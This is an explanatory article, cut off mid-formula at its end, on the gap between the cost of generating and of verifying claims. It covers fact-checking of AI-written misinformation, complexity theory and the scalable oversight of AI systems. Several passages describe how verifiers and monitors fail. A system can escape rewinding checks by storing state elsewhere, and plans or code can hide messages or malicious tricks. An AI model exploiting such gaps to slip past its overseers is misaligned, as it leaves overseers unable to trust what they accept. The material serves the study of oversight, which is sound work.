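# Generation cost and verification cost in information misuse and AI oversight

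## Generating, verifying and what each costs

The generation cost of a claim, proof, program or plan is the effort needed to produce it, and its verification cost is the effort needed to find out whether it is right. Either can be much larger than the other. When verification is harder, false claims and bad submissions can overwhelm the people who must judge them. When it is easier, a person or a simple computer program can supervise a much more capable system. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied this difference. It became a practical concern for editors, fact-checkers and AI developers once language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to write text and code, made plausible material easy to produce.

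Generation cost is the money, time or computation needed to produce one output, whether right or wrong. Verification cost is the money, time or computation needed to judge one output at a stated error rate. The cost ratio is verification cost divided by generation cost, so a ratio above 1 means that checking an output costs more than producing it. The verifier is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the output. It makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong output and a false rejection when it rejects a right one.

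Sudoku has a cost ratio well below 1 because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while the checker only reads nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for repeated digits. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives sudoku as a prime example of work that is much easier to check than to do. A careful checker will also make almost no errors of either kind.

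A rumour about a named official, by contrast, takes less work to make than to check. In July 2026 several social media users in India shared a letter in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi appeared to resign (Hindustan Times, *PM Modi has not resigned, PIB fact-checks 'letter' going viral*, 2026). A forger can type such a letter in minutes, but a checker can't tell from its wording whether it is genuine and has to ask people who would know. According to Mehta's *PIB Fact Check Debunks Fake Letter Claiming PM Modi's Resignation* (2026), the fact-checking unit of the government's Press Information Bureau had to confirm that nobody had issued or signed the document.

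Many tasks fall between these two. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, so the ratio is near 1. Preparation can also change the ratio by making answers easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that would otherwise be laborious to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for some programs. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, which is worthwhile only if there are enough answers to check.

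### What goes into a verification cost

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, takes the cost of generating each article from the model provider's usage records. It calculates the cost of checking by pricing an automated fact-checker's web searches at 2.5 cents each and adding the cost of the text the fact-checker reads and writes. Searching for evidence accounts for about two-thirds of the checking cost.

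When humans do the checking, the cost of verification includes their wages and depends on how long they must wait for a result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, reveals an error in milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. An experienced expert can often judge without waiting, but experience also raises the wage, and if the wage rises faster than the expert's speed, the quicker verdict costs more. The formula is a modelling assumption, not a measurement, but it explains why counting only the time spent reading can badly understate the cost of a verdict.

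The cost of verification depends on the stated error rate. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had small language models solve mathematics problems and fine-tuned versions of the same models judge the solutions. They allowed each judgment twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a solution, so the ratio of verification cost to generation cost is 2 for a single judgment. Because single judgments are noisy, the researchers averaged up to 32 of them for each solution. With 32 judgments, the ratio rises to 64 for the same task and model.

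### Cost and accuracy

A difference in cost is easily confused with a difference in accuracy. A language model has an accuracy gap when it judges answers correctly more often than it produces correct ones. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more reliably than "What is the capital of France?" Each question takes one short query, so the gap doesn't make the yes-or-no question cost less. Comparing raw accuracy can also overstate how well a model verifies. If 90% of the proposed answers are right, a verifier that always answers yes scores 90%, so the paper counts only what a model achieves beyond that.

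The two differences can point in opposite directions, as they did for Singhi and colleagues. Their baseline was a vote, in which the model solves a problem many times and the most common answer wins. Picking the solution with the best average judgment matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much computation once judging was counted. With 128 times the computation, it beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

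*Variation in Verification* (2025) compares two uses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 181 mathematics problems. GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens per problem when it solved the problems itself and 193 when it judged solutions from a much smaller model, a ratio of 0.4. The pass rate was the same. These figures exclude the smaller model's tokens, so the overall saving is smaller unless that model is almost free to run.

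Cheap checks can also become expensive when they are frequent. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that when a coding agent, a model that edits software over many steps, verified each of its steps, the run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as a run with no verifier. To offset their cost at that frequency, the checks would have had to shorten the run by up to 66%, but the largest reduction in the experiments was 19%.

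### Unsolicited and commissioned output

In misuse, an adversary pays to generate unsolicited material and the defender pays to check it. If the ratio of verification cost to generation cost is 10, an adversary who spends $1,000 on generation creates $10,000 of checking costs for the defender. The adversary also chooses the volume and has no reason to supply anything that would make checking easier. The defender cannot avoid the problem by not checking, because a forged letter that nobody checks keeps circulating.

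The sender does not have to be malicious. In a position paper, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that the work of producing a plausible scientific paper used to act as a rough filter, because few people would spend months of skilled work on something worthless. AI removes much of that work but leaves the cost of checking roughly where it was. An author writes the paper once, while each reviewer and reader who wants to know whether it holds up has to check it separately. The total load is the cost per check multiplied by the volume, and the filter works only while the community can handle that load.

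In AI oversight, the overseer commissions the work, can demand evidence with it and can reject it. The same party usually bears the costs of both generation and verification, so their sum matters to that party as well as their ratio. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds these powers into a protocol for a person reviewing a language model's claim, such as the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The reviewer picks a detail and the model must supply it. The claim is rejected if any check fails or time runs out. The burden of proof therefore falls on the system that made the claim, whereas a fact-checker cannot place that burden on the source of a rumour.

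Adding checks catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Suppose an answer must pass every check, and each check independently passes a wrong answer half the time and a right answer 98% of the time. Five checks cut false acceptance to about 3% but reject about 10% of right answers. Ten checks cut false acceptance to 0.1% but raise false rejection to 18%. Zhang and colleagues add that if total effort is fixed, more checks leave less effort for each, so the reviewer may become less reliable.

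An overseer who runs the AI system on its own machines can question it in a way that would be impossible with the anonymous author of a letter. As Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the system is then "not an external party". The verifier can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system cannot adjust its second answer to match the first, because it has no record of the first. This guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind.

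### The screening arithmetic

How much a verdict is worth depends on the verifier's error rates and also on what arrives to be judged. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct. Let t be the rate at which the verifier passes correct outputs, so that 1 − t is the rate of false rejection, and let f be the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Out of all outputs, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The correct share of what the verifier accepts is therefore

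pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). If half of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts all 500 correct outputs and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of what it accepts is correct. If only 1% are correct, it accepts 10 correct outputs and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% of what it accepts is correct. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it checks 990 wrong outputs instead of 500, and only 10 correct ones.

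Each check finds a correct output with probability pt, so finding one takes 1/(pt) checks on average. When t is near 1, this is about 1/p, or two checks at p = 0.5 and a hundred at p = 0.01. For an overseer who bears both the generation cost and the verification cost, the average cost of each correct output found is their sum divided by pt. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, remarks that an unreliable AI system is acceptable if checking its solutions is far easier than producing them. The formula supports this only if checks are easy enough to repeat a hundred times and accurate enough that the one correct output is not lost among false acceptances.

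Real verifiers are often worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of error rates from earlier work, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also cites a specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With those rates, the formula gives the following results.

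| Verifier | t | f | Correct share accepted, p = 0.5 | Correct share accepted, p = 0.01 | Checks per correct output found, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.000 | 0.050 | 95% | 17% | 100 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 71% | 2.5% | 119 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.608 | 0.020 | 97% | 23% | 164 |

The strict scoring model has the highest purity among the items it accepts but needs the most checks. Which matters more depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does. The rates also depend on the kind of error the verifier meets. Davidson and colleagues note that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than it will reject London. A value of f measured on crude mistakes will therefore be too optimistic for subtle ones.

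To keep 95% of accepted outputs correct at p = 0.01, the verifier in the worked example would need f of about 0.05%, which means passing only one in every 1,900 wrong outputs. A second check with the same 5% error rate would lower f to 0.25% and raise the correct share to 80%, if the two checks err independently. Two AI verifiers may well not, and Catalini and colleagues warn that they share blind spots. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives the general form of this limit for a system that generates candidates, keeps those its verifier accepts and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new correct outputs become rarer and the tolerable rate of false acceptance shrinks roughly in proportion, so a verifier that was good enough at the start can end up accepting mostly errors.

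The arithmetic applies equally to a verifier that hunts for fakes. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. The most precise of the independent tools caught 47.6% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references are invented, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, only about 16% of its flags are right, and a person has to look into every flag. The references it lets through are 98.9% genuine, against 98% with no tool at all. (Kim and colleagues call a wrongly flagged genuine reference a "false positive", which is a false rejection in the terms used here, while *Checking the Checkers* uses the same phrase for a false acceptance.)

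Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger AI system, including systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand" (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). It depends on the cost ratio because an overseer cannot redo every piece of work, and on p, t and f because these determine how far anyone can rely on the work that the overseer accepts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

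## What complexity theory says about checking and finding

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. It measures work in steps of computation instead of money or hours, usually for the hardest inputs of each size. Theorists treat a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³ steps. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical as n grows. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

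P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, which are extra information that makes an answer quick to check. More precisely, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program V that meets two conditions. If the answer for an input x is yes, V accepts the pair (x, w) for some certificate w of polynomial length. If the answer is no, V rejects (x, w) for every w.

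In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems, called NP-complete, are equivalent to this one, in that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield a fast algorithm for all. The standard one is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true, and a choice that does so is the certificate.

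### What a proof of P ≠ NP would establish

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. As of December 2026, it was still unknown whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of SAT, or of any other NP-complete problem, in polynomial time. In that case, for the hardest instances, the time needed to find an answer grows faster with instance size than the time needed to check one.

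A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that the instances people meet in practice are hard. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that work well on all the problems anyone cares about, and that P = NP could be true because of an algorithm too slow ever to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha, quoted in Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), similarly says that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A fast algorithm would also have uses well beyond breaking codes. A formal proof, written so that a small program can check every step, is a certificate for a theorem. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that if P = NP, a proof of any theorem could therefore be found efficiently, provided that the formal proof was not too long.

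The reasons for believing that P ≠ NP are informal. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two: many people have looked for a fast SAT algorithm and failed, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy at once. Failure to find an algorithm can mislead, as it did with a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2 to the power cn steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n / √(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, so it does not refute P ≠ NP, but the gap between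 finding and checking is narrower than the hypothesis implied.

A month later, new evidence pointed the other way. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had considered a warm-up to it since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computations that only add and multiply need more than polynomially many steps to evaluate the permanent, a particular sum of products of the entries in a table of numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the lower bound in Anthropic's proof as 2 to a power of order (log n)^(4/3) for an n-by-n table. Algorithms for SAT can do much more than add and multiply, so the result leaves P versus NP open. Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, but Fortnow, writing the following week, did not expect to see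 one in his lifetime.

### Factoring

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. RSA encryption depends on this difference. A user multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, and anyone who could recover the primes could read the user's messages.

In September 2026, Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude, and published its two 135-digit prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, which takes a computer far less than a thousandth of a second. Thirty years is nearly a billion seconds, so checking the factors takes less than a trillionth of the computing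 time needed to find them.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that it is NP-complete, so it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time method exists for quantum computers, but nobody has yet built a machine that could run it on such numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had found a practical polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. Aaronson, whose remarks about unpublished cryptographic results had set it off, rejected that version of the story, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

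### Claims that nothing is there

Short certificates for "yes" answers do not guarantee short certificates for "no" answers. A prover, the party arguing for a claim, can show that a formula has a solution by exhibiting one, but showing that it has none requires ruling out all 2ⁿ ways of assigning true or false to its n variables. Short arguments can do this for many formulas, though nobody knows a type of certificate that is short for every formula without a solution.

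The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is the problem of deciding whether a formula has no solution, since a single solution proves that the answer is no. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. A proof of that would also prove P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for SAT would identify both yes and no answers, which would make the two classes equal. Factoring is unusual in having short certificates for both answers. The full list of a number's prime factors shows whether or not it has one below a given limit.

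Many claims that matter in oversight have the coNP form. A reader of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gave the example of a plan that supposedly contains no hidden message. Even if the claim is true, having the plan does not make it easy to check. Similarly, a successful attack shows that a program has a vulnerability, but a failed attack does not show that the program is secure.

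### The halting example

Wentworth's own example is an extreme case of verification being harder than generation. The generation task is to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops, and a program that prints one word and ends is enough. The verification task is to decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

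A checker can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But no algorithm can calculate, for every program, how long the checker must wait before concluding that it will never halt.

Wentworth argues from this that the usual intuition that checking is easier than finding rests on a biased sample. People tend to think of equations, passwords and other problems in NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition then amounts to saying that checking is easier than finding wherever checking is easy. These examples therefore don't support a general law, but the argument doesn't affect particular tasks that have a quick check, such as factoring.

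One commenter answered that the intuition comes instead from ordinary life, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Wentworth replied that the selection happens there too, because people prefer to outsource work that is easy to judge. He added that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence. The commenter responded that nobody would be competent to write papers under such a rule either. Both are right that a stricter standard makes the task harder, so a fair comparison of effort has to set an acceptable error rate for the writer as well as the reviewer.

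### What the replies establish

Several commenters objected that Turing's theorem concerns a whole class of programs, while an overseer has to judge a particular one. For any single program, whether it halts is trivially computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer. The theorem therefore does not make any particular program impossible to judge, but this argument does not help the overseer find out which answer is right. Wentworth responded that the class matters again when an adversary picks the instance, because the verifier then has to handle whatever the adversary may send.

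A verifier can also refuse to judge hard cases. The commenter who had raised everyday experience compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that is too hard to follow. Another commenter suggested accepting only programs without loops or recursive calls (in which a piece of a program runs itself again). Every program that passes will halt, and the check is quick.

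That reply shows that a verifier can easily avoid false acceptances by tolerating false rejections. How many good solutions it rejects depends on the task. A great many useful programs need loops, and the rule rejects them all. If every adequate solution is complicated, a verifier who rejects whatever is unclear will accept nothing. A program can also look clear and contain a trick. The commenter expected that someone could point such tricks out, and cited entries in the Underhanded C Contest, whose participants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Once shown where to look, lay readers could fairly quickly recognise the tricks in the entries he had examined. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice tricks that were hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

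Other replies relied on what complexity theorists mean by verification, which is checking a proof rather than judging an answer without one. In the halting example, the generator supplies no proof. For a program with a loop, it could supply a whole-number quantity that starts at a positive value, falls by at least one on each pass and never goes below zero. The verifier then only has to confirm those properties. This shifts work from the verifier to the generator, which must now write a program that halts and also show why it does.

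One commenter went further and argued that, with a free choice of proof system, checking a yes-or-no problem never has to be harder than solving it. A verifier can rerun the solver's algorithm and compare the answers. The cost ratio would then be at most about 1, but only for a verifier who knows the algorithm and has the computing power to run it. The argument also doesn't cover a generator that builds a problem around its own secret choices. Someone who multiplies two random primes generates a number with exactly two prime factors, using very little computation. A verifier who receives only the number has no known fast way to confirm this in general, and rerunning the procedure would produce a different number. A verifier who also receives the primes needs only one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

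### Proof by questioning

When no short certificate is available, a verifier may still check a claim by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that need not trust it and has only polynomial time and a source of random numbers.

The classic example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Such a relabelling is a certificate that they are isomorphic, but there is no equally direct certificate that they are not. For example, a ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, yet no relabelling turns one into the other. This is obvious in a picture, but it may not be for two graphs with thousands of points. In that case, a prover can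 convince a verifier as follows.

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin and rejects the claim if they disagree.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and passes with probability 1/2. With a fresh coin flip and shuffle each round, the chance of passing k rounds by guessing is 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a million after 20 rounds. A truthful prover never fails a round, so extra rounds reduce false acceptances without causing false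 rejections.

The coin has to stay secret. A prover who could see it would pass every round, whether or not the graphs were isomorphic.

Interactive proofs exist for a much wider range of problems than this example. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, so even the claim "this formula has no solution" has an interactive proof.

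To check that claim without going through 2ⁿ cases, the verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false and translates the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 at every solution and 0 at every other choice of values. The prover now claims that the polynomial's values at all 2ⁿ choices add up to 0. To support this, the prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, supposedly the total over all choices for the remaining variables. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then the verifier replaces the first variable with a random number and asks the prover to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the second variable. After n rounds, every variable has been replaced by a number, and the verifier can evaluate the original polynomial directly.

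A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the verifier's random number will almost certainly expose the false polynomial or force the prover to send another in the next round. If both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime above 2ⁿ, the prover's chance of passing every check with a false total is below one in 10²⁵ for a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 500 conditions.

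The theorem keeps the verifier's work small but allows the prover's to be enormous, so it does not guarantee that any real AI system could act as the prover. Debate, a protocol in which AI systems dispute an answer before a weaker judge, grew out of the same theory.

The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, shows that anyone who holds a certificate for a claim in NP can rewrite it in polynomial time as a longer proof that can be spot-checked. The verifier reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below one in a million. By contrast, a reader who samples 20 lines from an ordinary million-line proof with one false step will almost certainly miss the error.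 The rewriting spreads the effect of any error so widely that many different spot checks would find it.

### How a verifier can help to generate

A verifier can also make generation easier. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that has to produce a string satisfying an exact constraint. The model can use a process verifier, which checks whether the beginning of a string can be continued in a way that satisfies the constraint.

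In the simplest example, the only acceptable string is a row of D zeros, and the model produces 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position. If a checker tests only finished strings, success takes an average of D × 2ᴰ calls to the model. If a perfect process verifier tests each digit as it appears, the average is 2D. For 20 digits, the averages are about 21 million calls and 40 calls, respectively.

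They also prove that generation can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when a finished answer is easy to check. Their example is the knapsack problem, in which the model has to choose weights from a list so that they add up exactly to a target. Checking an answer only requires adding up the chosen weights. A process verifier makes the task easy, because the model can go through the list and use the verifier to check whether including each weight, or leaving it out, still allows a solution. For 100 weights, this takes at most 200 checks.

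This verifier is much more powerful than one that checks finished answers. To decide whether a partial choice can still reach the target, it has to solve a knapsack problem on the remaining weights, so the difficulty has moved from the generator to the verifier. It also doesn't help with every hard task. In another construction, an acceptable string must contain an even number of ones, and the model can complete one only after a secret sequence of D − 1 digits. Any algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls to find that sequence. Every unfinished string can still end up with an even number of ones, so the process verifier accepts them all and provides no information about the secret sequence.

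Real process verifiers are trained models that make mistakes. Botta and colleagues trained one for a model that writes test cases for Python functions, and let that model erase its last few tokens when the verifier rejected the partial output. This improved accuracy, computational efficiency and output variety over standard sampling methods, but such an experiment does not provide the theorems' guarantees.

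### The conditions behind the theorems

All the positive results need an exact specification of what counts as correct. "These two numbers multiply to RSA-896" is an exact specification, but "this plan is safe" becomes one only when someone defines safety in terms a verifier can test. The results also need a source of help, such as a certificate, a prover that answers questions or, for Botta and colleagues, a verifier that can already determine which beginnings of an output can be completed correctly.

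Finally, the verifier has to follow the protocol. In the graph example, this means keeping the coin secret, shuffling afresh in every round and rejecting the claim after a single wrong answer. A verifier who excuses one wrong answer in 20 rounds raises the chance of accepting a false claim from about one in a million to about one in 50,000.

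## The cost of making a false claim and the cost of checking it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, or about ten times as much. This was an observation, and he had not measured the ratio. He had just watched a television talk show in which a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attacked each other. The remark, now known as Brandolini's law, spread widely in 2014 after someone posted a photograph of it from a conference talk.

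Exceptions to the law are easy to find. An amateur may spend years on a proof of a famous conjecture, and mathematicians often need only minutes to spot the mistake. The law also seems to hold more often than it does, because people remember fighting the false claims that spread and found defenders, while most false claims disappear without anyone refuting them. Verification cost covers only the work of finding out that a claim is false. "Refuting" it can also mean convincing the people who believe it, which can take years longer.

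### One claim through a fact-check

NYU Tandon's *True or false* summarises interviews with 21 professional fact-checkers in 19 countries. The fact-checkers described the steps of their work: choosing a claim, analysing it in context, consulting data and experts, writing up the results with a rating, and getting the report to readers. Suppose an online article reports that the US Federal Reserve has privately warned 40 regional banks that they may fail by March, and quotes a senior Fed economist by name.

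A fact-checker first has to notice the article and decide whether it is specific enough to check and harmful enough to matter. This might take a minute, but the checker has to do it for every article in the pile. If one article in 50 is worth pursuing, screening adds 50 minutes to each completed check. A polished article that cites real agencies is also more likely to be selected, and so to take up the time a full check takes.

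The checker then breaks the story into statements that can be true or false separately: the economist exists, she said what the story reports, the Fed wrote to banks, there were 40 of them, and the Fed mentioned March. This takes only careful reading, but each statement may need its own search.

The search for evidence takes much longer. A checker may learn from a staff directory within minutes that the Fed employs no such economist. That discredits the quotation, but the warning could still be true, because a real private letter would leave no public trace. The checker can spend hours on bank filings and press coverage without finding anything that confirms or refutes it.

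The people who know the answer work at the Fed and the banks. Writing to them takes ten minutes, but a reply may take days, and the article circulates in the meantime. Officials may also refuse to discuss confidential supervision, in which case the checker needs an independent banking specialist to judge whether the story is plausible. Finally, the checker writes up a verdict with enough evidence for readers to follow. If nobody at the Fed will talk, the verdict may have to be "unproven", which does little to stop the story from spreading.

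Search and expert contact are the expensive steps, and their cost depends mostly on whether a checker can settle the claim with public evidence. *VEX-Bench* includes a five-point scale of how hard an article is to check. At the lowest level, a checker can debunk the article in under a minute. The middle level requires hours of research or specialist reading, and the next requires an expert or restricted data. Articles at the top level contain several claims that need experts, and some of those claims may be impossible to verify. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents and a four-hour check costs $120.

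The invented articles in the benchmark often resemble the bank story. Most of the real names in them belong to institutions, including the Federal Reserve, while the invented names mostly belong to the people and contacts they cite. A checker can quickly confirm that the institution is real, but then has to search for a person who does not exist.

### What VEX-Bench measured

For this benchmark, published in September 2026, the researchers collected 5,880 articles by seven language models on 60 topics in fields such as health, politics and finance. Some articles were entirely invented and others distorted real news stories. An AI agent with web search, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4.

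| Model that wrote the article | Generation cost (cents) | Checking cost (cents) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

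The average is close to Brandolini's figure, but that is largely a coincidence of which models the researchers chose. The most expensive model cost 33 times as much per article as the cheapest, while the cost of checking varied by a factor of only 1.4, so the ratio depended mainly on the price of the writing model. If every check had cost 17.86 cents, the ratio would still have ranged from about 4 to 137. Halving the price of a writing model doubles the ratio without changing the checker's work. For a fact-checking organisation with a fixed budget, the cost per check and the number of articles that need checking are more useful than the ratio.

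Of the 17.86 cents, 11.46 paid for between four and five web searches per article. Even if searches had been free, checking would have cost 6.40 cents for the text that the agent read and wrote, more than four times the cost of generating the article. A checker has to read what real sources contain, even when the writer invented a source in one line.

Both cost figures are incomplete. The averages cover only articles that the models delivered in usable form, so they exclude what an adversary would spend on refused and failed attempts. The agent could search the public web but could not telephone anyone. Articles that looked expensive to verify tended to contain more claims for which it found insufficient evidence, so some of the 17.86-cent checks ended without an answer. The researchers treat the agent's findings as signals, not ground truth. They state no error rate, so 17.86 cents is what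 it costs to attempt verification, and a reliable verdict could cost much more.

At $30 an hour, even the one-minute human check costs about 34 times as much as generating an average article, and the four-hour check costs about 8,300 times as much.

### How many people do the checking

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026. Ryan made the count for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university group that has tracked these projects since 2014. The number peaked at 464 in 2024 and fell to 441 by the end of 2025. During 2025, more than 30 projects stopped publishing and 10 began. It was the first year in which closures outnumbered launches by three to one. There are still more than twice as many projects as in 2016.

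Fact-checkers' main difficulty is money. In early 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States and turned to corrections written by users. Nearly 160 projects worldwide were in its fact-checking programme at the time. The International Fact-Checking Network later surveyed more than 100 fact-checking organisations. Three-quarters said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year.

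The number of fact-checking projects does not show how much they can check, so Ryan uses ClaimReview, a tag that many fact-checkers attach to their articles so that search engines and apps can find them. Fact-checkers worldwide published about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, or roughly 250 a day, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024. At the average price in VEX-Bench, generating 38,000 false articles would cost about $550.

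Even without language models, no one could check everything a determined adversary could produce. Whether easier generation makes the problem much worse depends on how the balance between producing and checking articles changes as both increase, and on how many of the adversary's articles anyone needs to check.

### When both sides spend more

Military strategists use the term offense-defense balance for the relative ease of attacking and defending. A common measure is the ratio of spending an attacker needs to win, such as $3 million for every $1 million the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this measure treats the ratio as fixed, when it may change as both sides spend more.

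One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and at random. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D) / N

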